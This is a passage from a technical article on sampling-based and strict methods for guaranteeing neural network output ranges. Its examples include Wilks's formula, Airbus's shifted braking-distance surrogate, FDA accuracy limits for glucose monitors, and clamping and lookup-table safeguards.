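For small ε the formula is close to ln(1/δ)/ε, so the required sample grows much more slowly with higher confidence than with a lower outlier rate. Going from 95% to 99.9% confidence multiplies the sample by about 2.3, while making ε ten times smaller multiplies it by ten.

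The figure of 59 is well known in nuclear engineering, where analysts use Wilks's method to set an upper limit at the largest sampled output. That limit is too low only if all n outputs fall below the true 95th percentile, which happens with probability 0.95^n. This is the same arithmetic as before, and it works for any output distribution. According to *Wilks’ formula applied to computational tools* (2019), the method is popular because it is simple and fits well into established regulatory frameworks.

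Mui and Kozlowski checked the formula on a simulation of emergency spray cooling for a reactor fuel assembly. They ran the simulation 1,000 times, randomly varying 31 uncertain inputs, and recorded the peak temperature of the fuel cladding. They then drew 1,000 random subsets of 59 runs. The highest temperature in the subset exceeded the 95th percentile of the full set in 949 cases when the inputs had uniform distributions and in 948 when they had normal ones, close to the formula's prediction of about 951.

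A limit based on so few runs tends to be too cautious. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), of Idaho National Laboratory, compared such limits with the exact percentiles of a normal distribution. The true 95th percentile lies 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, but the 59-run limit averages 2.313, about 41% too far out. Analysts can reduce the overshoot by running more simulations and using a lower-ranked result. The second-largest result of 93 runs overshoots by 29%, and the third-largest of 124 runs by 24%.

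The formula also covers only one output at a time. Dakota, a software toolkit from Sandia National Laboratories, uses 59 samples by default, and its manual warns that Wilks sample sizes do not account for several outputs varying together. If an analyst derives limits for two outputs from the same 59 runs, each limit has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one is too low can approach 10%. A pass-or-fail test against ranges chosen beforehand avoids this problem. A sample fails if any output leaves its range, and 59 samples with no failures are again enough.

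### Good networks that fail the test

The test protects the public from bad networks, but it can also reject good ones. Suppose the requirement for the example network is that at most 2% of outputs exceed 1.8, with 95% confidence. The tester needs 149 samples without an outlier. The network's true outlier rate is 1.5%, so it meets the requirement, but it passes with probability 0.985^149, or about 11%.

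A larger test that allows some outliers repairs this. The tester chooses a sample size n and a number c, and accepts the network if at most c samples give outliers. The number c has to be low enough that a network with an outlier rate of 2% would pass at most 5% of the time. That probability comes from the binomial distribution, which gives the chance of each possible count of outliers in n independent draws. All four tests below meet this condition:

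| Samples | Outliers allowed | Chance of passing with a true rate of 1.5% | Chance of passing with a true rate of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 149 | 0 | 11% | 47% |
| 1,000 | 12 | 27% | 99.8% |
| 3,000 | 47 | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 6,000 | 101 | 89% | over 99.9% |

Larger tests work better because the observed fraction of outliers varies less from test to test, so the tester can tell 1.5% from 2%. The required sample size depends on how far the network's outlier rate is from the limit. A developer can stop at 1,000 samples if the rate is 0.5%, but needs about 6,000 if it is 1.5%. Running a small network 6,000 times is trivial, but 6,000 slow reactor simulations or measured braking runs can be prohibitive.

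The tester has to choose n and c before seeing any results. A developer who fails the 149-sample test might draw 149 new inputs and try again. A network with an outlier rate of exactly 2% passes a single attempt about 5% of the time but has a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten attempts.

### Other ways to bound the fraction

Several other statistical results have related uses. They all need random samples that represent the inputs the network receives in operation, so a change in those inputs undermines them.

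Bernstein's inequality gives a bound on the true outlier rate for any observed number of outliers. Write p for the true rate and q for the observed rate in n independent samples. The chance that p exceeds q by t or more is at most

exp(−n t² / (2p(1 − p) + 2t/3)).

The term p(1 − p) is the variance of a single yes-or-no result. When outliers are rare, this variance is small, so the engineer only has to add a small margin to the observed rate. For a single pass-or-fail limit, the binomial calculation is exact and therefore tighter than Bernstein's inequality. Bernstein's inequality is useful because it applies to any bounded quantity, not only yes-or-no results, and because mathematicians can build on it to get a bound for many limits at once.

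The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality bounds the fraction of outputs above a limit, for all possible limits at once. With confidence 1 − δ, for δ up to one half, the true fraction exceeds the fraction observed in n samples by at most the square root of ln(1/δ)/(2n), simultaneously for every limit. The engineer can therefore choose the limit after looking at the data. The inequality assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, but its margin is the same for every limit, even where outliers are rare.

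Suppose a tester finds 90 outliers in 6,000 samples, an observed rate of 1.5%, and wants 95% confidence:

| Method | Upper bound on the true outlier rate | Limits for which it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial calculation | 1.8% | one, chosen in advance |
| Bernstein | 1.95% | one, chosen in advance |
| DKW | 3.1% | all, including one chosen afterwards |

Only the first two show that the network meets a 2% requirement.

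Scenario optimisation applies when engineers fit something to the samples, such as a safety margin or the narrowest range that contains every sampled output. They choose d numbers that minimise an objective while satisfying a constraint in each of n sampled cases. The probability that their solution violates the constraint in more than a fraction ε of new cases is at most the probability of getting fewer than d outliers in n draws when the outlier rate is ε. For ε = 5% and 95% confidence, this requires 59 samples when d = 1, 93 when d = 2 and 124 when d = 3. Fitting the narrowest range therefore requires 93 samples, because both ends are fitted. Testing against a range chosen beforehand requires only 59, because neither end is fitted to the samples.

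The result assumes that the optimisation problem is convex, which roughly means that any blend of two acceptable choices is also acceptable. This holds for choosing the two ends of a range but not for choosing a network's weights, so an engineer cannot apply the formula to the training data and has to set samples aside.

In conformal prediction, the engineer gives each calibration case a score, such as the size of its error, sorts the scores and uses one near the top as the margin. The usual guarantee of average coverage needs only exchangeability, meaning that the order of the cases, including the new one, carries no information. If the cases are independent, the engineer can also calculate the confidence that the margin from a particular calibration set achieves a given coverage. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) uses this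 stronger guarantee. With 8,000 calibration cases and the second-largest score as the margin, it gets 99.9% coverage with 99.7% confidence.

This is the same binomial calculation as before, since the margin covers too little only if at most one of the 8,000 cases falls among the worst 0.1%. With the second-largest score, the calculation also gives the 9,230 calibration samples that Tumlin and colleagues report for NNV3 at 99.9% coverage with 99.9% confidence. Using the largest score would require only 6,905 samples, as in the zero-failure test, but the margin would usually be wider.

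### Finding where the outliers are

A developer cannot tell from an outlier rate which inputs to fix. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* presents ε-ProVe, a method that uses Wilks's tolerance limits to map safe and unsafe regions of inputs. It samples n points in a region and labels the region safe if every sampled output meets the requirement, or unsafe if every one violates it. Otherwise it cuts the region in two and repeats the process on each half, down to a minimum size. On the example network with a limit of 1.8, it would label most of the square safe and keep cutting near the corner (1, 1).

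A region labelled safe may still contain some outliers. Showing with 99.9% confidence that at least 99.5% of one region is safe takes 1,379 samples. With thousands of regions, the small chances of error add up, so each region needs more samples, but the increase is modest. About 3,250 samples per region are enough for 99.9% confidence in up to 10,000 safe regions together. The experiments used 3,500.

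For one small network with two inputs, ε-ProVe labelled 78.5% of the domain safe in 0.4 seconds. An exact count gave 79.1% but took 234 minutes. On one of the ACAS Xu collision avoidance networks, ε-ProVe labelled 97.5% safe in 27 seconds, while a million random samples gave an estimate of about 99.3%. ε-ProVe therefore misses some safe inputs near the boundary, which is less dangerous than labelling unsafe inputs safe.

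*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) computes a guaranteed range for the probability of a safe output, given the distribution of the inputs. The method uses samples to find the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs, then divides the input space into pieces along that boundary. If the pieces known to be safe held 98.2% of the probability and those known to be unsafe held 1.1%, the outlier rate would be between 1.1% and 1.8%. Further refinement narrows this range. The result needs an ε but no δ, because the samples only guide the search. Li and colleagues tested the method on benchmarks including ACAS Xu and a controller for a rocket lander.

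### Airbus's shifted surrogate

Airbus has applied a statistical criterion to a surrogate for braking distance. *A High Probability Safety Guarantee for Shifted Neural Network Surrogates* (2020), by Ducoffe, Gerchinovitz and Sen Gupta, states the one-sided requirement as a probability. A surrogate is (1 − ε)-safe if

P(surrogate(X) ≥ reference(X)) ≥ 1 − ε,

where X is a random input. Unlike the majoring points of Gauffriau and colleagues, the statistical method makes no assumption about either function. It only needs to evaluate both of them on sampled inputs.

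In the results Ducoffe presented in a 2022 talk, the team used 544,000 samples for training, 181,000 for calibration and 181,000 for testing. Ordinary training produced a surrogate with a mean squared error of 5.3, but it underestimated the reference on about 55% of test inputs, as expected when training penalises errors in both directions equally. A loss function that treats the two directions differently made little difference, with underestimates on 53% of inputs and a mean squared error of 5.7.

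The team added the largest underestimate in the calibration set to every prediction the surrogate made, so that no calibration case was still underestimated. If the worst calibration case were 12 metres too short, for example, they would add 12 metres to every estimate.

The absence of underestimates in the calibration set would be good evidence of safety if the engineers had chosen the shift in advance. They instead chose it to remove every underestimate from that set, so they would have found none however bad the surrogate was. Bernstein's inequality for a single shift does not apply to a shift chosen this way. The team therefore proved a bound that holds for all shifts simultaneously, including the one chosen after seeing the data. For a proportion 1 − δ of possible calibration sets, the true underestimation rate at every shift is at most the observed rate plus a small remainder.

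With δ = 10^-9, the proved underestimation rate was at most 0.0004, or one estimate in 2,500. On the test data, the rate was at most 0.00001, or no more than one underestimate in 181,000 samples.

The chosen shift is the largest of 181,000 calibration values, so Wilks's formula for the sample maximum applies directly. With the same δ, it gives a limit of 0.00011, which is tighter than the limit from the team's theorem. The theorem is more flexible, because it would also cover a smaller shift that left a few calibration cases underestimated. The DKW inequality would cover such a shift too, but its margin here would be about 0.0076, nearly 20 times the team's bound.

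Much of the gap between the proved rate and the test result comes from the extreme confidence level. At 95% confidence, Wilks's limit would fall to about 0.000017. Some aviation functions need far lower rates, and a later section discusses whether samples can ever establish them.

The shift made the surrogate less accurate. One bad calibration case raises every prediction, so a network that is accurate on average can still need a large shift. The team designed a loss function that includes an estimate of the eventual shift, so that training would also reduce the worst underestimate. The resulting surrogate had a mean squared error of 94 after shifting, compared with 112 and 142 for the two trained without this loss function. Its root mean squared error, which better reflects the size of a typical error, rose about fourfold with the shift, from 2.3 to 9.7.

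Ducoffe has since returned to strict methods for surrogates. *Robustness Verification* (Ducoffe, 2024) describes a check that the output stays between a lower and an upper limit for every input in a small region around a given point.

### Networks too large for a strict proof

The practical case for sampling is strongest for large networks with many inputs and outputs. Hashemi and colleagues studied segmentation networks, which assign a class such as "road" or "pedestrian" to every pixel of an image. Their network for street scenes has 12.5 million parameters and produces about 8.3 million numbers per image, one for each class at each pixel. They say existing strict verifiers do not scale to such models.

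Guarantees for individual pixels do not solve the problem. If each of the 691,200 pixels has a 0.1% chance of leaving its permitted range, adding up those chances gives a total far above 1, which places no limit at all on the chance that some pixel does. Hashemi and colleagues instead built one region for the whole output:

1. They changed an image at random within set limits, for instance by darkening some of its pixels, and recorded the network's outputs for up to 4,000 changed versions.
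2. They compressed these outputs to a smaller number of dimensions and enclosed them in a convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains them all.
3. They drew 8,000 more versions and measured how far each output lay from the nearest point of that shape, including the error from the compression.
4. They enlarged the shape by a margin based on the second-largest score.

With 99.7% confidence, the enlarged shape contains the network's whole output for at least 99.9% of such random changes. It gives a range for every number in the output. A pixel counts as robust if the range for its original class lies entirely above the ranges for the other classes.

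Analyzing the street-scene network took 18 minutes on average. A simpler version of the method, with 921 samples and 99% coverage, took 3.5 minutes on a network with 65.9 million parameters. The running time depends mainly on the number of samples and how long the network takes to process an image.

Tumlin and colleagues applied a related method to TinyYOLO, a network that detects objects in images. They checked three of the 72 properties in a competition benchmark, taking 111 to 132 seconds for each, and all three held at the stated coverage and confidence. They add that the computed region may omit the outputs of some inputs, and that an adversary could look for those inputs.

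### How far outliers can stray

A bound on the share of outliers does not limit their size. In the example network, outputs above 2 − h, for small h, come from a share 3h²/8 of the square. The largest of 149 sampled outputs is therefore typically about 1.89, while the true maximum is 2. A tester needs about 20,000 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing an output above 1.98.

The difficulty grows quickly with the number of dimensions. In *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026) studied how well samples can recover the full set of states that a moving system may reach. They point out that an estimate can miss only a tiny probability and still omit a region far from everything it includes. They proved that, in the worst case, any method based on independent samples needs a number of samples proportional to (e^(LT)/r)^k, apart from factors that do not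 involve r, to bring the whole estimate within a distance r of the true set. Here k is the number of state variables, T is the time over which the system moves, and L limits how fast nearby states can separate. With six variables, halving r therefore multiplies the number of samples needed by 64. In their experiments, choosing the starting points adversarially reduced the number of samples but did not remove this growth.

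The sample size is still independent of the number of inputs. In any number of dimensions, 59 samples with no outliers show with 95% confidence that at most 5% of outputs are outliers, but not whether those outliers miss the permitted range by a centimetre or a kilometre.

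## The case for two limits: a narrow range for most outputs and a wider one for the rest

Suppose two networks estimate braking distance, and each is wrong by more than two metres at 1% of stops. One is never wrong by more than 2.5 metres, while the other is sometimes wrong by 60. Both pass a statistical criterion that tolerates errors above two metres at 1% of stops. A single limit on every output can distinguish them, but it has to be wide enough for a good network's worst error. If that error is 10 metres, on some icy road, the limit must be at least 10 metres, and a network that is wrong by 9 metres at every stop will also pass.

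A tiered criterion sets separate limits on how often the network may be noticeably wrong and on how wrong it may ever be. Together they also limit the average. If the error is at most a on a share 1 − ε of inputs and at most b on all of them, its average size is at most

(1 − ε)a + εb.

With an inner limit of a = 2 metres, an outer limit of b = 10 metres and at most ε = 1% of errors between the two, the average error is at most 2.08 metres. The average could be as high as 10 metres with only the outer limit, and if that were removed instead, a few enormous errors could make it arbitrarily large.

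Doctors have proposed a rule of exactly this form. A 2013 consensus on glucose meters for critically ill patients, restated in *Continuous glucose control in the ICU*, suggested that 98% of readings should be within 12.5% of a reference value and the remaining 2% within 20%. (For readings below 100 mg/dL, milligrams per decilitre, the inner limit is 10 mg/dL.)

Two limits also let engineers use proof and sampling where each takes little computation. Suppose the example network must keep 98% of its outputs in [0, 1.8] and all of them in [−1, 2]. Interval propagation proves the outer range in one pass, because even its loose bound fits inside that range, and 6,000 random samples will usually establish the inner one. Two limits help only if the system can survive any output in the outer range. If an error of 10 metres is as deadly as one of 60, the second limit has to be tighter, and the proof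 may again need a lot of splitting.

### The US rule for continuous glucose monitors

A continuous glucose monitor has a sensor under the skin that produces an electric current in proportion to the glucose around it. An algorithm converts the current into a reading, typically every few minutes. Some monitors send their readings directly to an insulin pump, so a wrong reading can do harm before anyone sees it.

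FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) sets accuracy limits for these monitors, codified as 21 CFR 862.1355. The manufacturer has to run a clinical study that compares the monitor's readings with laboratory measurements of blood taken at the same time. FDA sorts the readings into three bands, gives each band an inner and an outer error limit, and sets one more limit for all readings together. For each limit, the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for the percentage of readings within it, not just the observed percentage, has to exceed FDA's minimum, so each limit is a statistical criterion with δ = 5%.

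The table compares those minimums with the lower bounds that two Dexcom monitors achieved in adults. The figures for the G7 15 Day, which FDA cleared in April 2025, come from FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*. Those for the older G6 come from Innolitics, which republishes FDA's device records.

| Monitor's reading | Error limit | Bound must exceed | G6 | G7 15 Day |
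|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70 mg/dL | ±15 mg/dL | 85% | 85.4% | 89.3% |
| 70 to 180 mg/dL | ±15% | 70% | 71.4% | 83.0% |
| Above 180 mg/dL | ±15% | 80% | 82.8% | 85.4% |
| Below 70 mg/dL | ±40 mg/dL | 98% | 98.6% | 98.8% |
| 70 to 180 mg/dL | ±40% | 99% | 99.1% | 99.4% |
| Above 180 mg/dL | ±40% | 99% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| All readings | ±20% | 87% | 88.2% | 92.0% |

The FDA also forbids any reading below 70 mg/dL when the blood value is above 180, and any reading above 180 when the blood value is below 70. Either mistake would lead someone to treat the opposite condition. At most 1% of measurements may show glucose rising by more than 1 mg/dL a minute when it is actually falling by more than 2, and the same limit applies to the reverse mistake.

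For low readings the rule therefore has three levels. At least 85% must be within 15 mg/dL of the blood value, at least 98% must be within 40 mg/dL, and none may correspond to a blood value above 180 mg/dL. The middle band has no such absolute limit, so the rule allows a monitor to read 100 when the blood value is 30 or 400, provided that such errors stay within the 1% that FDA tolerates outside ±40%. The G7 15 Day produces 288 readings a day, so 1% would be about three a day for a wearer whose readings all fell in that band.

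The rule applies to the finished device and does not mention how the algorithm works. Dexcom submitted the G7 15 Day partly to introduce a new glucose algorithm. FDA's summary does not state whether it is a neural network, but the same limits apply either way. A proof about the network alone could not replace the clinical study, because much of the error may come from the sensor or the wearer's body. The limits have not changed since. Innolitics' *Dexcom G7 Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2026) reproduces them with a clearance from June 2026.

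### What one monitor's results show

The G7 15 Day study covered 130 adults and 20,255 pairs of readings and laboratory values. The device met every limit in the table and gave no forbidden readings.

Some errors in the middle band were nevertheless very large. Only two laboratory values in the study were below 40 mg/dL, and for one of them the monitor displayed a value between 81 and 120. It also displayed a value in that range at least once when the laboratory value was between 301 and 350. Both errors count towards the tolerated 1%, just as an error of 41% would.

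FDA's confidence bounds are also much lower than would be expected from the number of readings. Of the 2,192 readings below 70 mg/dL, 93.2% were within 15 mg/dL. If those readings were independent, the lower bound would be about 92.3%. The reported bound is 89.3%, which would be expected from about 113 independent readings, close to the number of people in the study. This is probably because one person's readings tend to be wrong together, so a thousand more readings from the same people add little evidence. Testing a braking network on consecutive frames from the same few drives has the same problem.

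Small errors can matter too if a decision depends on a threshold. With the low-glucose alert set at 55 mg/dL, the monitor missed 17.4% of low episodes, and 53% of its alerts were false. A reading of 60 when the true value is 50 is well within the inner limit but triggers no alert. Error limits of any width don't solve this problem, so a manufacturer has to test the alerts separately.

The percentages apply only to adults. For children, the manufacturer has to satisfy FDA that the accuracy is similar, or justify leaving the data out. In FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for Abbott's FreeStyle Libre 2, the lower bounds for low readings at ages 6 to 17 are 77.6% within 15 mg/dL and 96.9% within 40 mg/dL. FDA cleared the device, although both are below the adult minimums of 85% and 98%.

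### A proposal for aviation that relaxes the rate

Dalla Corte (2026), in *Safety Process for AI-based Application*, a master's thesis written with the helicopter division of the manufacturer Leonardo, proposes numerical limits for aviation networks that estimate a quantity. The central measure is the exceedance rate, the share of test cases in which the error is larger than a threshold τ:

ExR(τ) = (number of cases with |error| > τ) / (number of cases).

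The limits depend on how serious a misleading output would be. For a "major" failure, the worst class that the European regulator's current guidance allows for AI, there are three requirements:

- Over the whole test set, the exceedance rate must be at most 5% − g. Here g is a generalisation margin, which allows for the true rate being higher than the measured one.
- In each critical subgroup, such as flights at night in poor visibility, it must be at most 7.5%.
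- The threshold τ must be no wider than the operational tolerance, the largest error that the operation can accept.

For "minor" failures the two rates double, to 10% − g and 15%.

Both limits in this proposal restrict how often errors may exceed the permitted range. Difficult conditions get a higher permitted rate, and the range stays the same. Dalla Corte intends the subgroup limit to stop the error from "exploding" where the network is weakest, but an exceedance rate counts an error just over the threshold the same as one a hundred times larger.

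The thesis applies the scheme to a network that helps helicopter pilots line up with a runway. The network uses the last 12 seconds of flight data, sampled five times a second, to predict how much the helicopter's latitude and longitude will change over the next 10 seconds. Dalla Corte derives a tolerance of 0.2 nautical miles, about 370 metres, from an existing navigation standard. If the network made five predictions a second, a 5% outlier rate would allow 15 predictions a minute to exceed that tolerance by any distance.

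An outer limit would be easy to add in this case. The system is designed for ground speeds of up to 160 knots, at which a helicopter covers about 820 metres in 10 seconds. Ordinary software could discard any prediction of a longer movement, which would limit the error of the remaining predictions to about 1,640 metres.

Dalla Corte presents the 5% as a requirement on the network alone, which is safe only in combination with runtime monitoring, fallback functions, human oversight and limits on operation. In the runway example, separate software switches the guidance off when the inputs leave the intended domain, and the network has no control over the aircraft. The case for the proposal therefore depends on how well those safeguards work.

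The generalisation margin makes the first requirement stricter than it looks. Dalla Corte asks for δ = 0.0001 and suggests Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an observed rate can be from the true one. It gives g as the square root of ln(2/δ)/(2n) for n independent samples:

| Independent samples | Margin g, in percentage points | Highest exceedance rate that passes |
|---|---|---|
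| 1,000 | 7.0 | none |
| 10,000 | 2.2 | 2.8% |
| 100,000 | 0.7 | 4.3% |

Under Hoeffding's inequality, a network tested on fewer than about 1,980 samples would fail even if it never exceeded the threshold. The inequality is a poor choice for rates this low, since the zero-failure test described earlier needs only 180 samples to show a rate of at most 5% with the same confidence. Dalla Corte accepts any valid method, so a developer can use the exact binomial calculation instead.

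The subgroup requirement has no margin, which is a weakness. In an illustration in the thesis, the worst subgroup has 96 samples. If the test set also had 96 samples from that subgroup, a network that exceeded the threshold on 10% of such inputs would have about a 24% chance of a measured rate below 7.5%. Dalla Corte leaves the margin out because the subgroup check is meant only to find weak areas, and because collecting more samples there would make the data set less representative. The second reason isn't convincing, since a tester could collect extra night-time samples and use them only for the night-time figure.

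### Computing the wider range

In both of these schemes somebody fixes the ranges and then tests the device. An engineer may also want to work in the other direction and ask how wide a range has to be to contain a given share of outputs. Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues (2024), in *SAVER*, present a toolbox that does this by sampling. It works in three steps:

1. Draw random inputs and run the network on each of them.
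2. Measure how far each output is from the edge of the permitted range, counting the distance as negative if the output is inside.
3. Find the smallest number θ such that the required share of these distances is at most θ.

The range must grow by θ on every side if θ is positive, and can shrink if θ is negative. The method makes no assumptions about the network. With several outputs, the range can have any shape, as long as one can calculate the distance to its edge.

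One of their examples is deliberately difficult. A small ReLU network with four inputs and two outputs receives inputs from a Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values so often that its average does not exist. The permitted range is a circle of radius 20,000 around zero, and the aim is to contain 99.9% of outputs, with 99.9% confidence. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues chose the large radius as a cautious guess and then used two methods to shrink it:

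| Method | Samples | θ | New radius | Samples left outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DKW inequality | 3,800,452 | −19,232.62 | about 767 | 0.1% |
| Scenario optimisation | 12,510 | −3,779.28 | about 16,221 | none |

Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues say both new ranges ensure 99.9% coverage. That is correct for the scenario method, but the DKW calculation proves only 99.8%. They set the DKW radius so that exactly 99.9% of the samples are inside, without subtracting a margin for sampling error. With this many samples, the DKW inequality allows the true share to be up to 0.1 percentage points lower than the observed one.

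The true share is still probably very close to 99.9%, because random variation in a sample of 3.8 million is tiny. But the gap matters if 99.9% is the requirement, and enlarging the circle is not a practical way to close it. Proving 99.9% with a margin of 0.1 points requires all 3.8 million samples to be inside the circle. For this kind of distribution, doubling the radius roughly halves the share of outputs beyond it. If 0.1% of outputs are beyond a radius of 767, extrapolation suggests that the furthest of 3.8 million samples would typically be millions of units from the centre, so the circle would need a radius that large.

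A better fix is to rank the samples by distance, as in Wilks's method, and use the binomial calculation. A radius that leaves about 3,610 samples outside, instead of 3,800, is enough to prove 99.9% coverage with the same confidence. By the same extrapolation, that radius would be about 810.

The scenario result is valid but about 20 times wider than necessary. Its radius is the distance of the furthest sample, and only about one output in 21,000 would fall beyond it. The toolbox also uses a conservative formula for the sample size, which gives 12,510 samples where the zero-failure formula gives 6,905 for the same guarantee. The extra samples tend to increase the radius, because the furthest of 12,510 is usually further out than the furthest of 6,905.

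In a more practical example, a network uses pictures from a camera under an aircraft's wing to steer the aircraft along a runway. The aircraft starts five metres from the centreline and should be within one metre of it after 100 metres, in at least 90% of runs with random noise added to the pictures. The network failed this test, so the toolbox enlarged the limit to 1.9 metres with DKW and 2.25 metres with the scenario method. The DKW calculation used 381 simulated runs and a margin of 10 percentage points, so the 1.9-metre limit is proven for only 80% of runs.

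### When the outer limit is only statistical

The network with Cauchy inputs cannot have a strict outer range, because its inputs have no limits and its outputs grow with them. An engineer would have to restrict the inputs first, or accept an outer range that holds for all but a very small fraction of outputs.

Such a limit is more useful the faster large errors become rare. In the two-input example network, 1.5% of outputs exceed 1.8. Making the tolerated fraction 100 times smaller raises the limit only to 1.98, and no output ever exceeds 2, so a statistical outer limit is almost as good as a strict one. In the Cauchy example, the same change makes the radius about 100 times larger, and the few outputs beyond any outer limit make the average size of the output infinite. The formula for the average error at the start of this section works only if the outer limit has no exceptions.

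An engineer can't reliably determine from samples alone which of these situations applies, because the outputs that would distinguish them are too rare to appear. Unlike a proved range, a statistical outer limit depends on the same assumed input distribution as the inner limit, so both can fail if that distribution is wrong.

FDA's ban on opposite readings allows no exceptions, but a finite study can show only that such readings are rare. Finding none among 2,192 low readings would show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is at most 0.14%, if the readings were independent. If a faulty sensor or an unusual wearer causes such errors, the relevant sample is the 130 participants, and with the same confidence, up to 2.3% of wearers could be affected.

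A ban tested in this way also penalises thorough manufacturers. Suppose one in 10,000 low readings is forbidden. A study with 2,192 independent low readings would miss the problem about 80% of the time, compared with about 14% for a study with 20,000. Because the rule fixes no sample size, a manufacturer can improve its chance of passing the ban by collecting less data. The other limits have the opposite effect, because their confidence bounds make them harder to pass with a small study. FDA could remove the conflict by restating the ban as a very low limit on the fraction of forbidden readings, which manufacturers would have to show they meet with a required confidence.

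A device has to meet all seven of the rule's limits, each with 95% confidence. If it truly violates any one of them, it has at most about a 5% chance of passing that limit, and so at most about a 5% chance of passing all seven. The seven 5% error rates therefore don't add up to a 35% chance of wrongly passing a bad device.

### When somebody chooses the limit after seeing the data

A tester who sets the outer limit at the largest error in the sample, as Airbus did for its shifted surrogate, needs a formula that accounts for this choice. Alternatively, the tester can choose the limit on one set of samples and check it on another. Dalla Corte similarly requires the developer to fix and document the subgroup boundaries before the final test.

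However, correct statistics do not make the chosen limit safe. The taxiing network missed its one-metre requirement. Widening the limit to 2.25 metres describes the network's behaviour accurately, but it doesn't give the aircraft more room on the runway. Someone who knows the runway and the aircraft has to decide whether 2.25 metres is acceptable, preferably without knowing that the network needs a limit that wide to pass.

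FDA may have fitted the glucose rule to a device in this way. In December 2017, Dexcom asked FDA to classify the G6, and FDA responded by creating the new category and its limits. The G6's lower bounds are less than 1.5 percentage points above the minimum for six of the seven limits, and 2.8 points above it for the seventh, which covers high readings. The minimums are also lowest in the middle band, where the G6 was least accurate. FDA's order lists the risks of wrong readings but does not derive the percentages from them.

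If FDA set the limits with the G6 results in mind, the fact that the G6 met them is weak evidence that it is accurate enough. It would mostly show that FDA considered the G6 acceptable. Later devices face a fairer test, because FDA had fixed the limits before their manufacturers ran the studies.

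## The case for enforcing the range outside the network

Dalla Corte's 5% limit relies on other parts of the aircraft to catch the bad predictions. Engineers can apply the same idea to a strict requirement by letting the network err and designing the surrounding system so that no outlier reaches the brakes or the pilot. The surrounding code is often short and simple enough to verify with the methods engineers already use for ordinary software.

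How well this works depends on whether the code outside the network can detect an outlier. If the requirement limits the output itself, the code only has to compare the output with two fixed numbers. If the requirement limits the error, the code would need the correct answer, and a system that could always compute that in service would have little need for a network.

### Clamping and projection

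The simplest mechanism is a clamp. For a permitted range [l, u], it computes

clamped output = min(max(y, l), u).

Outputs inside the range stay as they are, and the others move to the nearer end. The guarantee holds for any network, however badly trained, and for any input, even an unforeseen one. The programmer has to test separately for NaN ("not a number"), a value that computers return for undefined operations such as 0/0. Every comparison with NaN is false, so the check "if y is above 1.8, return 1.8" doesn't catch it.

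In the two-input example, a clamp at 1.8 changes the 1.5% of outputs that were too high, so the strict criterion for [0, 1.8] then holds. The clamp can make an output more or less accurate, depending on the correct answer. At the input (1, 1), the network returns 2. If the correct answer is 1.7, the clamp reduces the error from 0.3 to 0.1, but if the correct answer is 2, it introduces an error of 0.2. If the network returns 0.5 for an input whose correct answer is 1.7, the clamp leaves the error unchanged.

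A clamp never increases the error as long as the correct answer lies in the permitted range. It therefore suits a throttle, where no correct command exceeds 100%, but not a braking distance capped at 60 metres if the vehicle may need 80 on ice.

Clamping doesn't help much with a one-sided error limit either. To guarantee that an estimated braking distance is never too short, the code would need a floor that is never below the reference distance. That floor would already be a safe estimate, and the network could only make it longer.

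Some requirements limit several outputs together. Suppose a network commands two motors whose combined power must not exceed 1, and it returns 0.8 and 0.6. Projection replaces this pair with the nearest permitted one, 0.6 and 0.4. *Pinet* (2025) defines the projection of an output y as the point z in the permitted set that minimises the squared distance ‖z − y‖². The set must be convex, but it can change with the input, so a motor's limit could depend on its temperature.

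*CAffNet* (2026) proves that its network's outputs always satisfy limits on their weighted sums, even if the weights and limits vary with the input. The guarantee is weaker for curved limits. *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly approximates these with straight limits and adjusts the output to fit. Under certain regularity conditions, this satisfies the curved limits to any chosen tolerance. An engineer who needs to meet a limit exactly can aim for a slightly stricter one.

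Developers can include the projection in training, so that the network learns to produce outputs that are good once corrected. However, *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) notes that researchers know less about how far the result is from the best permitted answer, particularly when the projection changes the output a lot.

The same approach works for advice. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (2021) adds a correction layer that guarantees all 45 ACAS Xu collision avoidance networks follow the stated safety rules. For one rule, correcting the advice lowers the measured accuracy because the labels came from the original networks, which sometimes broke that rule. Disagreeing with an unsafe label therefore counts as an error.

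### A table of corrections

If engineers know the correct answer for every input, they can find all of the network's mistakes before it enters service and store the corrections. This is possible for ACAS X because its decision table provides the correct answers. The table needs at least 4 GiB of memory, which makes it too large for a recent flight management computer with 512 MB.

In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021), Damour, De Grancey and colleagues combined networks with an extract of the table for situations where the networks and the table disagree. In *Towards Certifiable AI in Aviation* (2024), Christensen, Zaeske and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) developed a general data format for such extracts, which store only the points where the network fails. They call the combination of network and extract a Safety Net.

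DLR's August 2026 study, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* by Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), is the first systematic comparison of network designs for this purpose. A Safety Net works as follows:

1. Engineers train a network on every entry of the table. They set no entries aside for testing, because the aim is to memorise a known table and not to generalise from a sample.
2. They run the trained network on every entry and compare its advice with the table's.
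3. They store each entry that the network gets wrong, with the correct advice, in a small lookup table.
4. In flight, the software searches the lookup table first and runs the network only if the current input is not there.

The combined system therefore agrees with the original table at every entry. A bad network only makes the lookup table larger.

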